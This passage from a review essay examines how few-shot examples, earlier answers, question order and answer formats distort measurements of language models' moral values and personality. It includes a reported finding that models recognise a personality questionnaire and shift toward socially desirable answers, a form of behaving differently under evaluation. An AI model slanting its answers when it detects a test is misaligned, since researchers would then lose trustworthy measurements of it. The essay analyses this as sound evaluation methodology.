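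Whether such a change is an improvement depends on the purpose of the test. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of prompting four models on moral questions with an accepted answer. The few-shot prompts contained five examples from the same dataset as the test questions. On short, everyday cases, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 94 percent accurate with or without the examples. On longer disputes from a Reddit forum whose users vote on who is at fault, Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak zero-shot and reached 60 percent with examples that included brief reasons. Thomas and colleagues point out that this gain may not carry over to other material, because the examples and the test came from the same source. The model may have learned how this forum assigns blame, which would help it predict the forum's verdicts but would contaminate a measurement of its own moral judgments.

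### Examples that carry a style along with a value

Even when a model learns a preference from its examples, it may learn the wrong part. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with examples that have two possible explanations. In one case, a user repeatedly chooses between AI tools for reviewing contracts. The user always picks the tool that tries to avoid harming people and adapts to its user, over one that corrects its past errors and behaves the same way for everyone. These choices don't show whether the user cares about harm or likes software that adapts.

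The test question then swaps the pairing. One tool avoids harm but never adapts, while the other corrects its errors and adapts. The model predicts which one the user would choose. The generalization rate is the share of such questions on which it picks the option with the user's value over the one with the accompanying feature. A rate of 1 means the model always follows the value, 0 means it always follows the feature, and 0.5 means it favours neither.

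Across nine models and nearly 105,000 answers, the average rate was 0.30, so the models followed the surface feature 70 percent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rate (0.40) and GPT-4.1 mini the lowest (0.23). Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Results also varied by value, with models following tradition in 51 percent of cases and universalism, a concern for the welfare of all, in 42 percent.

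Adding examples barely changed the rate, which was 0.30 or 0.31 whether the prompt contained a handful, 20 or 40. This is consistent with the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Every example fits both explanations equally well, so adding more doesn't change their relative probability, which still depends on the model's prior about what people care about.

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran three checks with human participants. In the first, participants classified attributes as deep values or shallow preferences. For the features used in the benchmark, about 90 percent of their judgements agreed with the researchers'. In the second, participants learned which value a user held and predicted which tool the user would pick, choosing the matching tool in 91 percent of 200 trials. In the third, they matched each option to a description of the value and feature it was meant to combine, with 98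 percent accuracy over 210 trials.

So the values were recognisable in the text, and unreadable questions can't explain the models' low scores. But none of the three checks had people learn from the examples and then take the split test, so there is no human rate to compare with 0.30. Someone who has always chosen adaptable tools may well keep choosing them. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw rate.

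The result shows how examples can transmit a style that a researcher mistakes for a value. A rate of 0.30 corresponds to log-odds of about −0.85, so the feature outweighs the value by that amount. Suppose a set of loyalty examples with some shared surface feature shifts the log-odds by 2.5 (an invented figure) on questions where the loyal answer also has the feature. If the two effects add, the value accounts for about 0.8 of the shift and the feature for about 1.7, so about two-thirds of the apparent change in loyalty would come from the feature.

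Ordinary dilemmas can contain such pairings by accident. In the case of the brother's secret, the loyal action is to keep quiet and the truthful one is to confront somebody. If many of the loyalty examples are like this, a model could learn to favor inaction, and a researcher would record it as loyal. A dilemma in which loyalty requires action, such as lying to the police to protect a friend, would help to distinguish loyalty from a preference for inaction.

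The benchmark provides only limited evidence here because the models were predicting a user's choice. A model that misreads what a user values might still apply its own values consistently when asked what it would recommend.

### Answers that survive a change of order

A master's thesis, *Measuring Preferences and Biases in Large Language Models* (Karanikolopoulos, 2026), suggests that examples change position effects, so the fixed order in Yuan and colleagues' test question may be a problem. Karanikolopoulos tested the base versions of five model families on sentences with a blank and two options for filling it. Each question appeared with the options in both orders, and an answer counted as stable if the model chose the same option both times. The table gives the percentage of stable answers on WinoGrande, a set of difficult common-sense puzzles.

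| Base model | No examples | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 15.0 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 46.5 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.0 | 69.0 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.0 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0 | 82.0 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

The first example produced most of the gain. On sentences easy enough for a small child, all five models gave stable answers at least 95 percent of the time with no examples. So an unfamiliar format can't be the only cause of their instability on the puzzles. When a model is uncertain about the content, it seems to choose an answer by its position.

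A stable answer can still be wrong. With five examples in the prompt, EuroLLM's stable answers on WinoGrande were correct 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models' least confident stable answers were correct only about 55 to 60 percent of the time. Moral dilemmas have no answer key to reveal such errors, and a weak leaning that happens to survive a change of order would look the same as a firm one.

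Examples also changed which position the models favoured. Without examples, Gemma chose the same position regardless of which option was there on 46 percent of the puzzles, and in 81.5 percent of those cases it chose the first position. With one example, it did this on 31 percent of the puzzles and chose the second position in about three-quarters of those cases. Qwen's preference reversed more sharply, from 90.5 percent for the first position to 8.3 percent, although fewer of its answers depended on position.

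Suppose Gemma behaved this way on a test in which loyalty is always the second option, and that its stable answers were split evenly between truth and loyalty. With no examples, it would choose loyalty in roughly 36 percent of cases, 27 percent because of content and about 8.5 percent because of position. With one example, it would choose loyalty in 58 percent of cases, 34.5 percent because of content and about 24 percent because of position. The model would appear to have moved from truth to loyalty, even though its stable answers favoured neither. This extrapolates from puzzles to dilemmas, and from base models to any model a researcher might test, but a test that kept the options in one fixed order couldn't detect the problem if it occurred.

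Karanikolopoulos settled on five examples for a later set of tests on social stereotypes. For two of the three collections of questions, he wrote the examples on neutral subjects and alternated the position of the right answer. He gave the base and instruction-tuned models the same examples. In one collection, the probability of choosing the stereotyped option was 0.77 for the base Llama model and 0.66 for its instruction-tuned counterpart. The thesis varied the number of examples only on tasks with right answers, so we don't know whether that gap would be the same with other examples.

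### Replies that a program cannot read

Large experiments usually use a program to extract answers from the replies, and changing the examples may make that program fail more often. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five instruction-tuned models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. Their first program failed to find a topic in 19.5 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's replies with no examples and 76 percent with five. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, appeared to fall from 0.80 to 0.26.

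After Dwivedi and Soni rewrote the program, it failed on only 2 percent of the replies to five-example prompts, and the score on those prompts rose to 0.79. Most of the apparent collapse in ability had come from the program's failure to read the answers.

The same failure could make a model's values appear to change. A model might choose truth in 60 of 100 dilemmas and loyalty in the other 40. If adding examples to the prompt left those choices unchanged but led the model to explain half of its truth answers at length, the program would discard those 30 answers. The model would then appear to favour loyalty 57 percent of the time, in 40 of the 70 remaining answers.

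Something like this may have affected the smaller models in Yuan and colleagues' study. Llama-2-13B gave invalid replies to about 4 percent of the original questions, 12.8 percent when the examples favoured the first value, and 1.8 percent when they favoured the second. When the share of missing answers depends on which value the examples favour, a count of the remaining answers can be misleading.

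The corrected scores for Llama 3.3 70B form a U-shaped curve. It scored 0.91 zero-shot, 0.76 with one example and 0.64 with two, then recovered to 0.79 with five and 0.78 with eight. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples prompt the model to reason about them at length, and that a larger number brings it back to short answers. A simpler explanation for part of the curve may be that one to three examples can't cover all four topics, so a model that favours labels it has just seen would miss some of the others. The researchers also used one fixed pool of examples and always arranged them by topic, so the curve may partly reflect that particular set.

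Dwivedi and Soni attribute the unreadable replies to long explanations that name the topic only at the end. But the first program, as printed in the paper, searches the whole reply for a topic name and would have read such an answer correctly. They also limited replies to 20 tokens, or pieces of text, so the sample reply they print would have been cut off before it named its topic. Something else probably caused at least some of the failures. Without the raw replies, it is hard to know how far to trust the exact shape of the corrected curve.

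The effect of adding examples differed widely between models. GPT-4o mini improved from 0.84 zero-shot to 0.90 with eight examples. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 to 0.86 with one example but fell back to 0.55 with eight, while Llama 4 Scout did best with none. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score of the five models zero-shot and the lowest with two examples. Since rankings can change this much on a simple news-sorting task, a ranking of models by their values at only one number of examples deserves some suspicion.

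### Models that do not move

Examples changed answers in all of these designs, but by very different amounts depending on the model. The models that changed least do not necessarily have the firmest values. A small change indicates firm values only if the model understood what the examples had in common and kept its own answer anyway, and the evidence suggests that models often miss the common pattern.

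In the last column of Yuan and colleagues' results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its original choice in more than half of cases when examples favoured the other value, but in only 17 percent when the prompt named the value that should win. If the model had firmly preferred the original action, it should have kept that choice about as often in both conditions. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra inference that examples require, since the model has to work out the value and then apply it to a new case. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly found that telling models to go by the deeper value raised the generalization rate only from 0.30 to 0.33, although the models did well on a separate check that named the values involved.

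*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a test in which models saw 20 of a person's choices about who should receive a kidney, then predicted that person's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 64 percent of the time with or without the examples. Simple statistical models fitted to the same 20 choices did substantially better, so the examples contained usable information about the person's priorities. The newer Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 58 to 64 percent with the examples, which suggests that newer models may be better at learning from them. Accuracy can also miss an effect, because it stays the same if the examples correct some predictions and spoil as many others.

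A strong preference can also be easy to override. When models in Yuan and colleagues' study gave consistent answers, they chose truth over loyalty 93 percent of the time, the most lopsided result for any pair of values. Yet they also followed a priority stated in the prompt most readily on this pair, with nearly perfect agreement. They favoured the community over the individual less often, in 72 percent of cases, but followed the stated priority only about 60 percent of the time on that pair. A researcher who used zero-shot answers to judge how firmly the models held these preferences would therefore have ranked the two pairs in the wrong order.

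It would help to ask the model which value the examples favour before treating an unchanged answer as a sign of a stable value. If it can't identify the value, the unchanged answer shows only that the examples had no clear meaning for it. If it identifies the value correctly and still urges the brother to confess, that is better evidence of a preference for truth, though only against examples of that kind and number.

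## How a model's earlier answers affect its later ones

A prompt can contain examples even when the researcher supplied none. If a model answers a questionnaire of dilemmas in one conversation, its prompt for the tenth dilemma includes the first nine, each followed by the model's own answer. If most of those answers favoured loyalty, they amount to a set of examples favouring loyalty.

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire, once with each item in a separate conversation and once with all items in a single conversation. To test whether earlier answers worked as examples, they included only GPT-3.5-Turbo's most recent answers in the prompt, then gradually added more. The more answers the prompt included, the closer the model's responses came to those it gave with the full history.

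They also overwrote every earlier answer with option C, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", which the models normally chose for only two or three items. This caused GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo to choose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B to switch to it completely. These models are old, and the test doesn't show whether they copied the letter or the neutral opinion.

A shared conversation history also makes a model look more consistent. Across three orderings of the answer options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same rating to 45 percent of items in separate conversations and 91 percent in a single one. Sandhan and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a model can give the same ratings more often without having firmer values.

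In the earlier hypothetical case of two possible answerers, where the zero-shot chance of a truth answer was 0.68, two answers from separate conversations agree 56 percent of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). In a single conversation, the first answer changes how likely each answerer is, so agreement rises to 68 percent, even though a truth answer is no more likely overall. Ten answers from one such conversation give about as much information as three from separate conversations, and a standard error calculated as if the ten were independent will be little more than half the correct size.

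### The effect of a single answer

Armstrong measured how one earlier answer affects a later one in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The test covered 120 entities (activities, foods, animals and social groups), with six yes-or-no questions about each. For chess, the questions included whether it is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Pairing each question with every other question about the same entity, in both orders, gave 3,600 pairs.

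For each pair, Armstrong put the first question in the conversation, inserted Yes or No as though the model had said it, and then asked the second question. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that one word. Armstrong calls the resulting difference the coupling:

coupling = log-odds of Yes on question 2 after Yes on question 1 − log-odds of Yes on question 2 after No on question 1

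In an example with invented numbers, a model is asked "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The log-odds of a Yes to the second question are −0.5 (38 percent) after a Yes to the first and +1.0 (73 percent) after a No, so the coupling is −1.5. A negative coupling makes sense here, because someone who considers chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. A positive coupling would mean that a Yes to the second question was more likely after a Yes to the first than after a No.

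The coupling doesn't measure how far either answer moves the model from its zero-shot response. If the model's log-odds were +0.8 when it was asked only about the hobby, then the inserted No barely changed them and the inserted Yes caused nearly all of the difference. This matters because a model taking a real questionnaire gives its own first answer. If it would almost always say Yes to the first question, the effect of a No matters little in practice.

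Switching the first answer changed the probability of a Yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in every model except the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, where the change was 71 points. These averages include many questions on which the model was almost certain. In about two-thirds of the pairs Armstrong used to test the instruction-tuned models, the model gave its preferred answer to the second question at least 99 percent probability when that question was asked alone. Even a large shift in log-odds can barely change a probability that high.

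Many couplings were negative, so simple repetition can't explain the results. Base models came closer to repeating themselves than their instruction-tuned versions did. The share of positive couplings was 93 percent in the base version of Mistral-7B and 48 percent in the instruction-tuned one, compared with 74 and 52 percent for Qwen3-4B and 63 and 44 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Giving a questionnaire in one conversation could therefore shift the two versions' answers in different directions, and a researcher might attribute the resulting gap to a change in values during training.

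### A trace inside the network

Armstrong then looked for the cause inside the models. As a network processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. For each question, Armstrong took the activations at the first answer when it was Yes and subtracted the activations when it was No. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, and it captures how changing the answer from No to Yes changed the network's activations at that point.

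Next, Armstrong compared the directions for the two questions in each pair, using a score that is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. Pairs with more similar directions tended to have higher couplings. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model, on entities not used to choose where in the network to look. It fell to between 0.27 and 0.68 when Armstrong controlled for how similar the questions' wording and the model's internal states before answering were.

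A correlation doesn't show that the network uses the direction, so the last step was to remove it. Armstrong averaged the directions from many questions into one shared direction, then held the activations along it at a typical value across a range of layers. This left at most 17 percent of the coupling in every model. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75 percent. The influence of an earlier answer therefore seems to depend mostly on a trace of having said Yes or No that is shared across topics.

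Researchers can't simply delete this trace and measure values without it, because deletion also changes answers to questions asked alone. Even the gentlest version of the procedure reversed 34 percent of those answers from Qwen3-4B and 40 percent from Qwen3-1.7B. The deleted direction evidently also carries part of these models' general tendency to say Yes or No.

The trace's effect on the next answer can depend on the system prompt. In the main condition, Armstrong asked the models to answer as "a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey". Under this prompt, 12 percent of couplings in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 were positive, compared with 81 percent when the prompt described a helpful assistant.

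The change was visible in the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to later text. The ten heads that contributed most to the coupling under the survey prompt had the opposite effect under the assistant prompt. Armstrong ran the same comparison on five other models and found no such reversal. Where such a reversal occurs, a correction for earlier answers estimated under one system prompt could increase the error under another.

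The main results are also limited as evidence about a model's own values because the model was playing a survey respondent. Someone who says that most politicians are honest is probably a trusting person, so it makes sense for a model playing that respondent to take the first answer into account when giving the second. Most value studies question the model as an assistant, where this inference is less natural. The questions in Armstrong that came closest to testing values were about whether members of various professions are honest or care about the public good, and none set one value against another.

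### Question order and near-certain answers

If a model's earlier answers affect its later ones, the order of the questions should matter, as it does for people. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 percent of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57 percent did when asked about Al Gore first. For Gore, the figure was 68 percent when respondents were asked about him first and 60 percent when they were asked about Clinton first.

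Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested whether a language model follows a regularity found in such polls. The QQ (quantum question) equality states that the probability of giving different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders:

q = P(answers differ, A asked first) − P(answers differ, B asked first) = 0

In the Clinton–Gore poll, the two probabilities were 0.221 and 0.225, although the individual ratings had moved by up to eight points. The prediction comes from a model of judgement that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, and earlier researchers found that the prediction holds approximately in 72 sets of human data. But Kang proves that a respondent who repeats the first answer a fixed fraction of the time, and otherwise answers afresh, also satisfies it exactly, so the prediction doesn't require anything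 quantum.

Kang tested 18 pairs of questions on one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whose couplings had reversed in Armstrong's study. Ten pairs came from old surveys, three were copies with the names changed, and five were new. For each pair, Kang recorded the probabilities of the two answers to the first question, then inserted each answer in turn and recorded the probabilities of the answers to the second. Kang multiplied the probability of each first answer by the probabilities of the second answers that followed it to get the probability of every combination. Kang then repeated this with the questions in the other order and, for the 13 pairs with lettered options, also swapped the letters.

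Kang counted a pair as satisfying the equality if q was within 0.02 of zero. By that standard, five pairs satisfied it and 13 violated it. But for 17 of the 18 pairs, the model assigned more than 99 percent probability to one answer at most of the points where Kang measured it. It still did so for seven of eight pairs when told to answer as an average American adult in the year of the original survey.

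The result is hard to interpret when every answer has a probability close to 0 or 1. The two answers then either almost always differ or almost never do, so under one assignment of letters q must be close to −1, 0 or 1. If one answer flips when the order changes, q can jump from about 0, a pass, to about 1 or −1, the largest possible failure. A model that says No to everything always passes. In these cases, neither a pass nor a failure is much evidence of how one answer influences the next.

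One of Kang's question pairs passed the test despite a large order effect. In one order, the model answered Yes to both questions with probability 0.39 and No to both with probability 0.61. In the other order, it always answered No to both. The answers to the two questions always matched in both orders, so q was zero, but the probability of a Yes to each question differed by 0.39 between the orders.

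The results also depended on how the letters A and B were assigned. For a pair about the honesty of two politicians, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other. Four of the 13 lettered pairs passed under one assignment and failed under the other. The audit therefore provides little evidence about whether this model combines judgements as people do. But it shows that an answer with 99 percent probability can change when the researcher asks another question first or swaps two letters, so near-certainty on one prompt is weak evidence of a firm value.

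### When the model recognises the test

Earlier questions can change a model's answer even if its earlier answers don't. A single item such as "I worry about things" could appear in many contexts, but twenty such items are obviously a personality test.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches, varying the batch size from one to 20 items and starting a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, conscientious, open and agreeable when it saw 20 items at once than when it saw one at a time, and its average neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. Its average shift across the five traits was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. With ten items per batch, Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 standard deviations,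 Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by 0.18.

Salecha and colleagues proposed that the models recognise a personality test and then give socially desirable answers. After seeing five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify their source more than 90 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 45 percent of the time, and its answers shifted less. More persuasively, telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers even when the prompt contained only one item, and by about as much as showing five items together did. Copying earlier answers can't explain that shift, because a one-item prompt contains none.

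A habit of agreeing doesn't explain all of the shift either. When the researchers rewrote every item so that agreement lowered the trait score, the shift shrank to 0.54 standard deviations. Changing the order of the questions made little difference. But a model that answers 20 items in one reply has its earlier ratings in context when it writes each new one. Recognition could start the shift and the earlier ratings could then reinforce it. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

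The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2024, but later work has found similar shifts. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) asked four models to answer health questionnaires as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were healthier when all the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, but its alcohol score instead suggested heavier drinking.

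O'Malley acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from other effects of showing the items together, such as a longer and more clinical prompt. The isolated answers weren't obviously more accurate, either. They produced a depression score of 13.5 to 17.5 for this random member of the public, compared with an average of about 3 in the German general population. O'Malley warns against a close comparison because the prompt didn't specify an age or sex, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on treating isolated answers as the truth.

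A model's answers can also depend on whether it receives a questionnaire all at once or one item at a time. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to answer psychological questionnaires in the role of a therapy client. In one of its reasoning modes, ChatGPT scored the maximum for worry when it received one question per turn, and close to the minimum when it received them all together. Gemini Pro scored close to the maximum both ways. ChatGPT often recognised the complete questionnaires, which could plausibly explain its lower score, but Gemini often recognised them too and still reported severe symptoms.

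### One conversation or many

The simplest remedy is to start a fresh conversation for every item, so that no answer can affect another and the model is less likely to recognise the questionnaire. This also removes a possible source of false agreement between different measurements, which is why Kocielnik and colleagues retested stated intentions and behaviour in separate conversations.

Yet comparing average scores can miss the effect of a shared history. In another experiment, Khadangi and colleagues counted how often the chatbots used themes such as punishment and shame when describing their training. Over whole sessions, a continuous conversation and a series of fresh ones differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. But the themes became more frequent from question to question in the continuous conversation and less frequent in the fresh ones. By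 the eleventh question, the fresh conversations produced only three-quarters as many as the continuous one. Researchers testing whether history matters should therefore compare later answers as well as overall averages.

Random order is easier to run, because the questionnaire can stay in one conversation. It spreads the influence of earlier answers across the items but doesn't remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked about the brother's secret on its own has log-odds of −1.0 for loyalty, a 27 percent chance. Each of four other dilemmas adds 0.3 if it comes first. If the question about the brother comes last, the model chooses loyalty 55 percent of the time. In random order, two of the other dilemmas come before it on average, and the figure is about 40 percent. That is a fairer summary of the questionnaire than either extreme, but still well above 27 percent. The runs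 in which the question comes first also serve as tests in a fresh conversation.

The size of the problem depends on the model and on what the researcher wants to know. Sandhan and colleagues found that the GPT models' personality profiles hardly changed with question order, while those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when all the items on one trait were grouped together. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a model answered a media survey as many different invented people. For some items, up to 32 percent of these personas changed their answer when the order was random, compared with up to 14 percent when the researchers repeated the fixed order. The study's main conclusions about where the panel differed from real respondents stayed the same, but question order would be a greater concern for a researcher interested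 in a single item.

A third option is to keep the shared conversation and model the dependence by adding a term to the working equation for the earlier answers, estimated from many random orders. A full model needs a separate coupling for every ordered pair of questions, or 380 couplings for 20 questions. A simpler version might use only the number of earlier loyalty answers, but it could miss that some dilemmas have much more influence than others. Kang derives what q should look like if, for instance, a model repeats No more readily than Yes, but didn't fit these formulas to the data. Near-certain answers would have made the fit uninformative. The estimates would also need repeating for each system prompt, given the reversal that Armstrong found.

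Sandhan and colleagues object to asking each question in a fresh conversation, which they call the "Disney World" test, because a deployed model usually answers in the middle of a conversation that already contains its earlier replies. The objection is fair for claims about how a model behaves over a long exchange, but a fresh conversation suits a narrower claim about how the model answers when the dilemma is the first thing a user asks. A transcript of 100 personality items isn't a normal conversation either, and Sandhan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to open-ended conversations.

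Evidence on whether ordinary conversation changes a model's later answers is mixed and comes mostly from models playing characters. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), symptom scores rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of five models. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports almost no change in characters' self-ratings between the sixth and eighteenth turns. Neither result shows how conversation would affect the assistant's own choice between truth and loyalty.

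Researchers can keep a realistic history without letting the questionnaire add to it. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), the experimenters paused a conversation, gave the questionnaire in a copy, and then continued the original without it. A researcher measuring values could take a long conversation about family problems and make a new copy for each dilemma. Every dilemma would then follow the same history, and no answer would serve as an example for the next.

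## Answer formats: forced choice, option order and neutral answers

The order and form of the answers offered in a dilemma can decide which one a model gives, even in a fresh conversation. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. All of them had an "A-bias", a tendency to choose whichever answer was labeled A. A model that picks A 80 percent of the time when two answers appear in random order has an A-bias of 0.30. Reversing the options in the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one. When the researchers averaged over all orders, the base models' answers came close to an even spread, whatever the question. Earlier studies had compared models' answers with those of demographic groups to find out whom a model represents. The best match was usually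 the group whose answers were closest to an even spread.

The order and wording of options affect people's survey answers, and Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether they affect models in the same way. They used nine models and 2,578 pairs of questions, with five kinds of change. These included adding a "don't know" option, reversing the order of the options, and removing the middle option from a rating scale, which tends to push people towards the mild answers on either side. No model reacted as people do to all five, and every model also reacted to typing errors, which people ignore. Corrections that work for human surveys therefore can't simply be applied to models.

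*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines how forced choice affects language models' answers to the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten told the model to pick one of the four. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions they tested gave no valid answers. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63 argued both sides of the proposition and only six declined to answer.

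The researchers then used increasingly drastic prompts to force the models to choose an answer, ending with a claim that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. Llama 2 complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned such consequences, and GPT-4 hardly ever complied. Among the models that complied, small changes of wording produced contradictory answers from GPT-3.5 on 23 of the 62 propositions and from Mistral 7B on 14.

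Röttger and colleagues next asked for free text that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5's usual answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 propositions and Mistral's on 23, and neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any. This one-sided pattern suggests that one format favours agreement or the other favours disagreement, but the experiment can't show which. They recommend "local" claims about a model's opinions, tied to the setting of the test.

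### Format effects and differences between countries

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined three assumptions behind claims that a model shares a culture's values. The first, stability, is that the result doesn't depend on incidental features of the test. The second, extrapolability, is that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others. The third, steerability, is that a prompt can make a model answer as people from a given culture would. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

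To test stability, the researchers gave the models 180 opinion questions and either reversed the rating scale or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the human data, 0.114 is the standard deviation between countries, or roughly how far a country typically is from the average across countries.

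In a less direct test, the models judged pairs of job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly altered the apparent preference on five of six cultural dimensions, though the effects were small. Asking for reasons before the rating altered three, and so did asking the model to play a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager. The role change is weaker evidence that the preferences are unstable, because a coach and a manager could reasonably want different things from a letter.

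The extrapolation test is harder to interpret. Khan and colleagues had the models answer for 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the grouping based on all six dimensions only slightly better than chance. The same was true of real survey data, so the problem isn't specific to models. Each model also answered for a different set of 13 countries, so differences between models could have been mistaken for differences between cultures.

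In the steerability test, models had to answer as people from each of 15 countries. Their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised few-shot prompt, built from real human answers, reduced the ratio to 1.94. The examples seem to have brought the models much closer to human opinion in general without making them good stand-ins for any one country. Part of the remaining distance may be an artefact of comparing a model's single category with a figure that summarises many people.

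### When swapping the order hides the bias

Researchers usually correct for position effects by presenting the options in both orders. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which asked models which of two acts was morally worse, calls this standard practice. But Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that presenting both orders can make an extreme position effect look like a balanced opinion.

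They wrote 18 dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as loyalty and fairness, and no law or rule settles the matter. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 in each order, in Korean and with a single letter. The researchers summarised the answers with an index of extremity:

extremity = mean over dilemmas of |P − 0.5| × 2

P is the share of the 40 answers that favour the first value. The index is 1 if a model always chooses the same value within each dilemma, and 0 if it splits its answers evenly in every dilemma. A low score does not necessarily mean that the model is neutral or undecided.

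One dilemma set fairness against the greatest total benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B on all 20 draws in each option order. B stood for a different value in each order, so P, the share of answers choosing fairness, was 0.50, and the dilemma added |0.50 − 0.5| × 2 = 0 to the index. A model that found the two values equally important and mixed its letters in both orders would also score 0. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the order changed, so its P was 0.93 and the dilemma added 0.86.

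Position lock can also hide a clear leaning. Suppose that in the working equation content contributes −2 to the log-odds of loyalty, favouring truth, and labelling an action B adds 6 to that action's log-odds. The log-odds of loyalty are then +4 when loyalty is B and −8 when it is A. The model chooses loyalty 98 percent of the time in one order and almost never in the other, for an average of 49 percent and an extremity of 0.02. Without the letter effect, it would choose truth 88 percent of the time. Averaging the log-odds across the two orders would recover the −2, but with 20 draws per order the model would most likely answer B every time, and the −2 could not be estimated from those answers.

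Won and colleagues therefore counted the dilemmas on which a model's most common letter was the same in both orders. They then retested the three models with the lowest extremity under two other conditions. In the first condition, the Claude models had answered through Anthropic's command-line program and DeepSeek through an agent program with a small output budget. In the second, the researchers sent the questions directly through the developer's API with reasoning off, and in the third, they allowed the models to reason before answering.

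| Model | Measure | Original program | Direct, no reasoning | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Position lock | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Position lock | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| | Position lock | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |

DeepSeek returned empty replies without a reasoning budget, so it has no middle figure. For Opus, the whole rise in extremity came with the change of program, with reasoning off before and after. Allowing reasoning lowered the lock further but barely changed the index. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus used the option to reason on only 127 of 720 draws.

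Some apparent lock will occur by chance. A model that is equally likely to answer A or B on each draw has a 41 percent chance of a majority for A in 20 draws, the same for B, and an 18 percent chance of a tie. The probability of a majority for the same letter in both orders is 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, so this would happen in about six of 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's original 11 are clearly above that, but Sonnet's nine could be chance. Opus's later figures of seven and four are not evidence of a lock either, and the fall from seven to four involves only three dilemmas.

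### A correlation that follows from the arithmetic

Across the nine models, extremity and position lock correlated at −0.986, largely because of how the two measures are defined. A fully locked dilemma adds 0 to the extremity index and any other dilemma adds at most 1, so extremity can hardly exceed one minus the locked share. Opus had 61 percent of dilemmas locked, which gave it a ceiling of about 0.39, and it scored 0.34.

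The ceiling is approximate because a dilemma counts as locked whenever the majority letter is the same in both orders. If a model answers B 20 times in one order and 15 times in the other, P is 0.375 and the locked dilemma still contributes 0.25. DeepSeek could therefore score 0.06 even if every dilemma were locked. Won and colleagues base their argument on the repeated measurements and don't use the correlation as a significance test.

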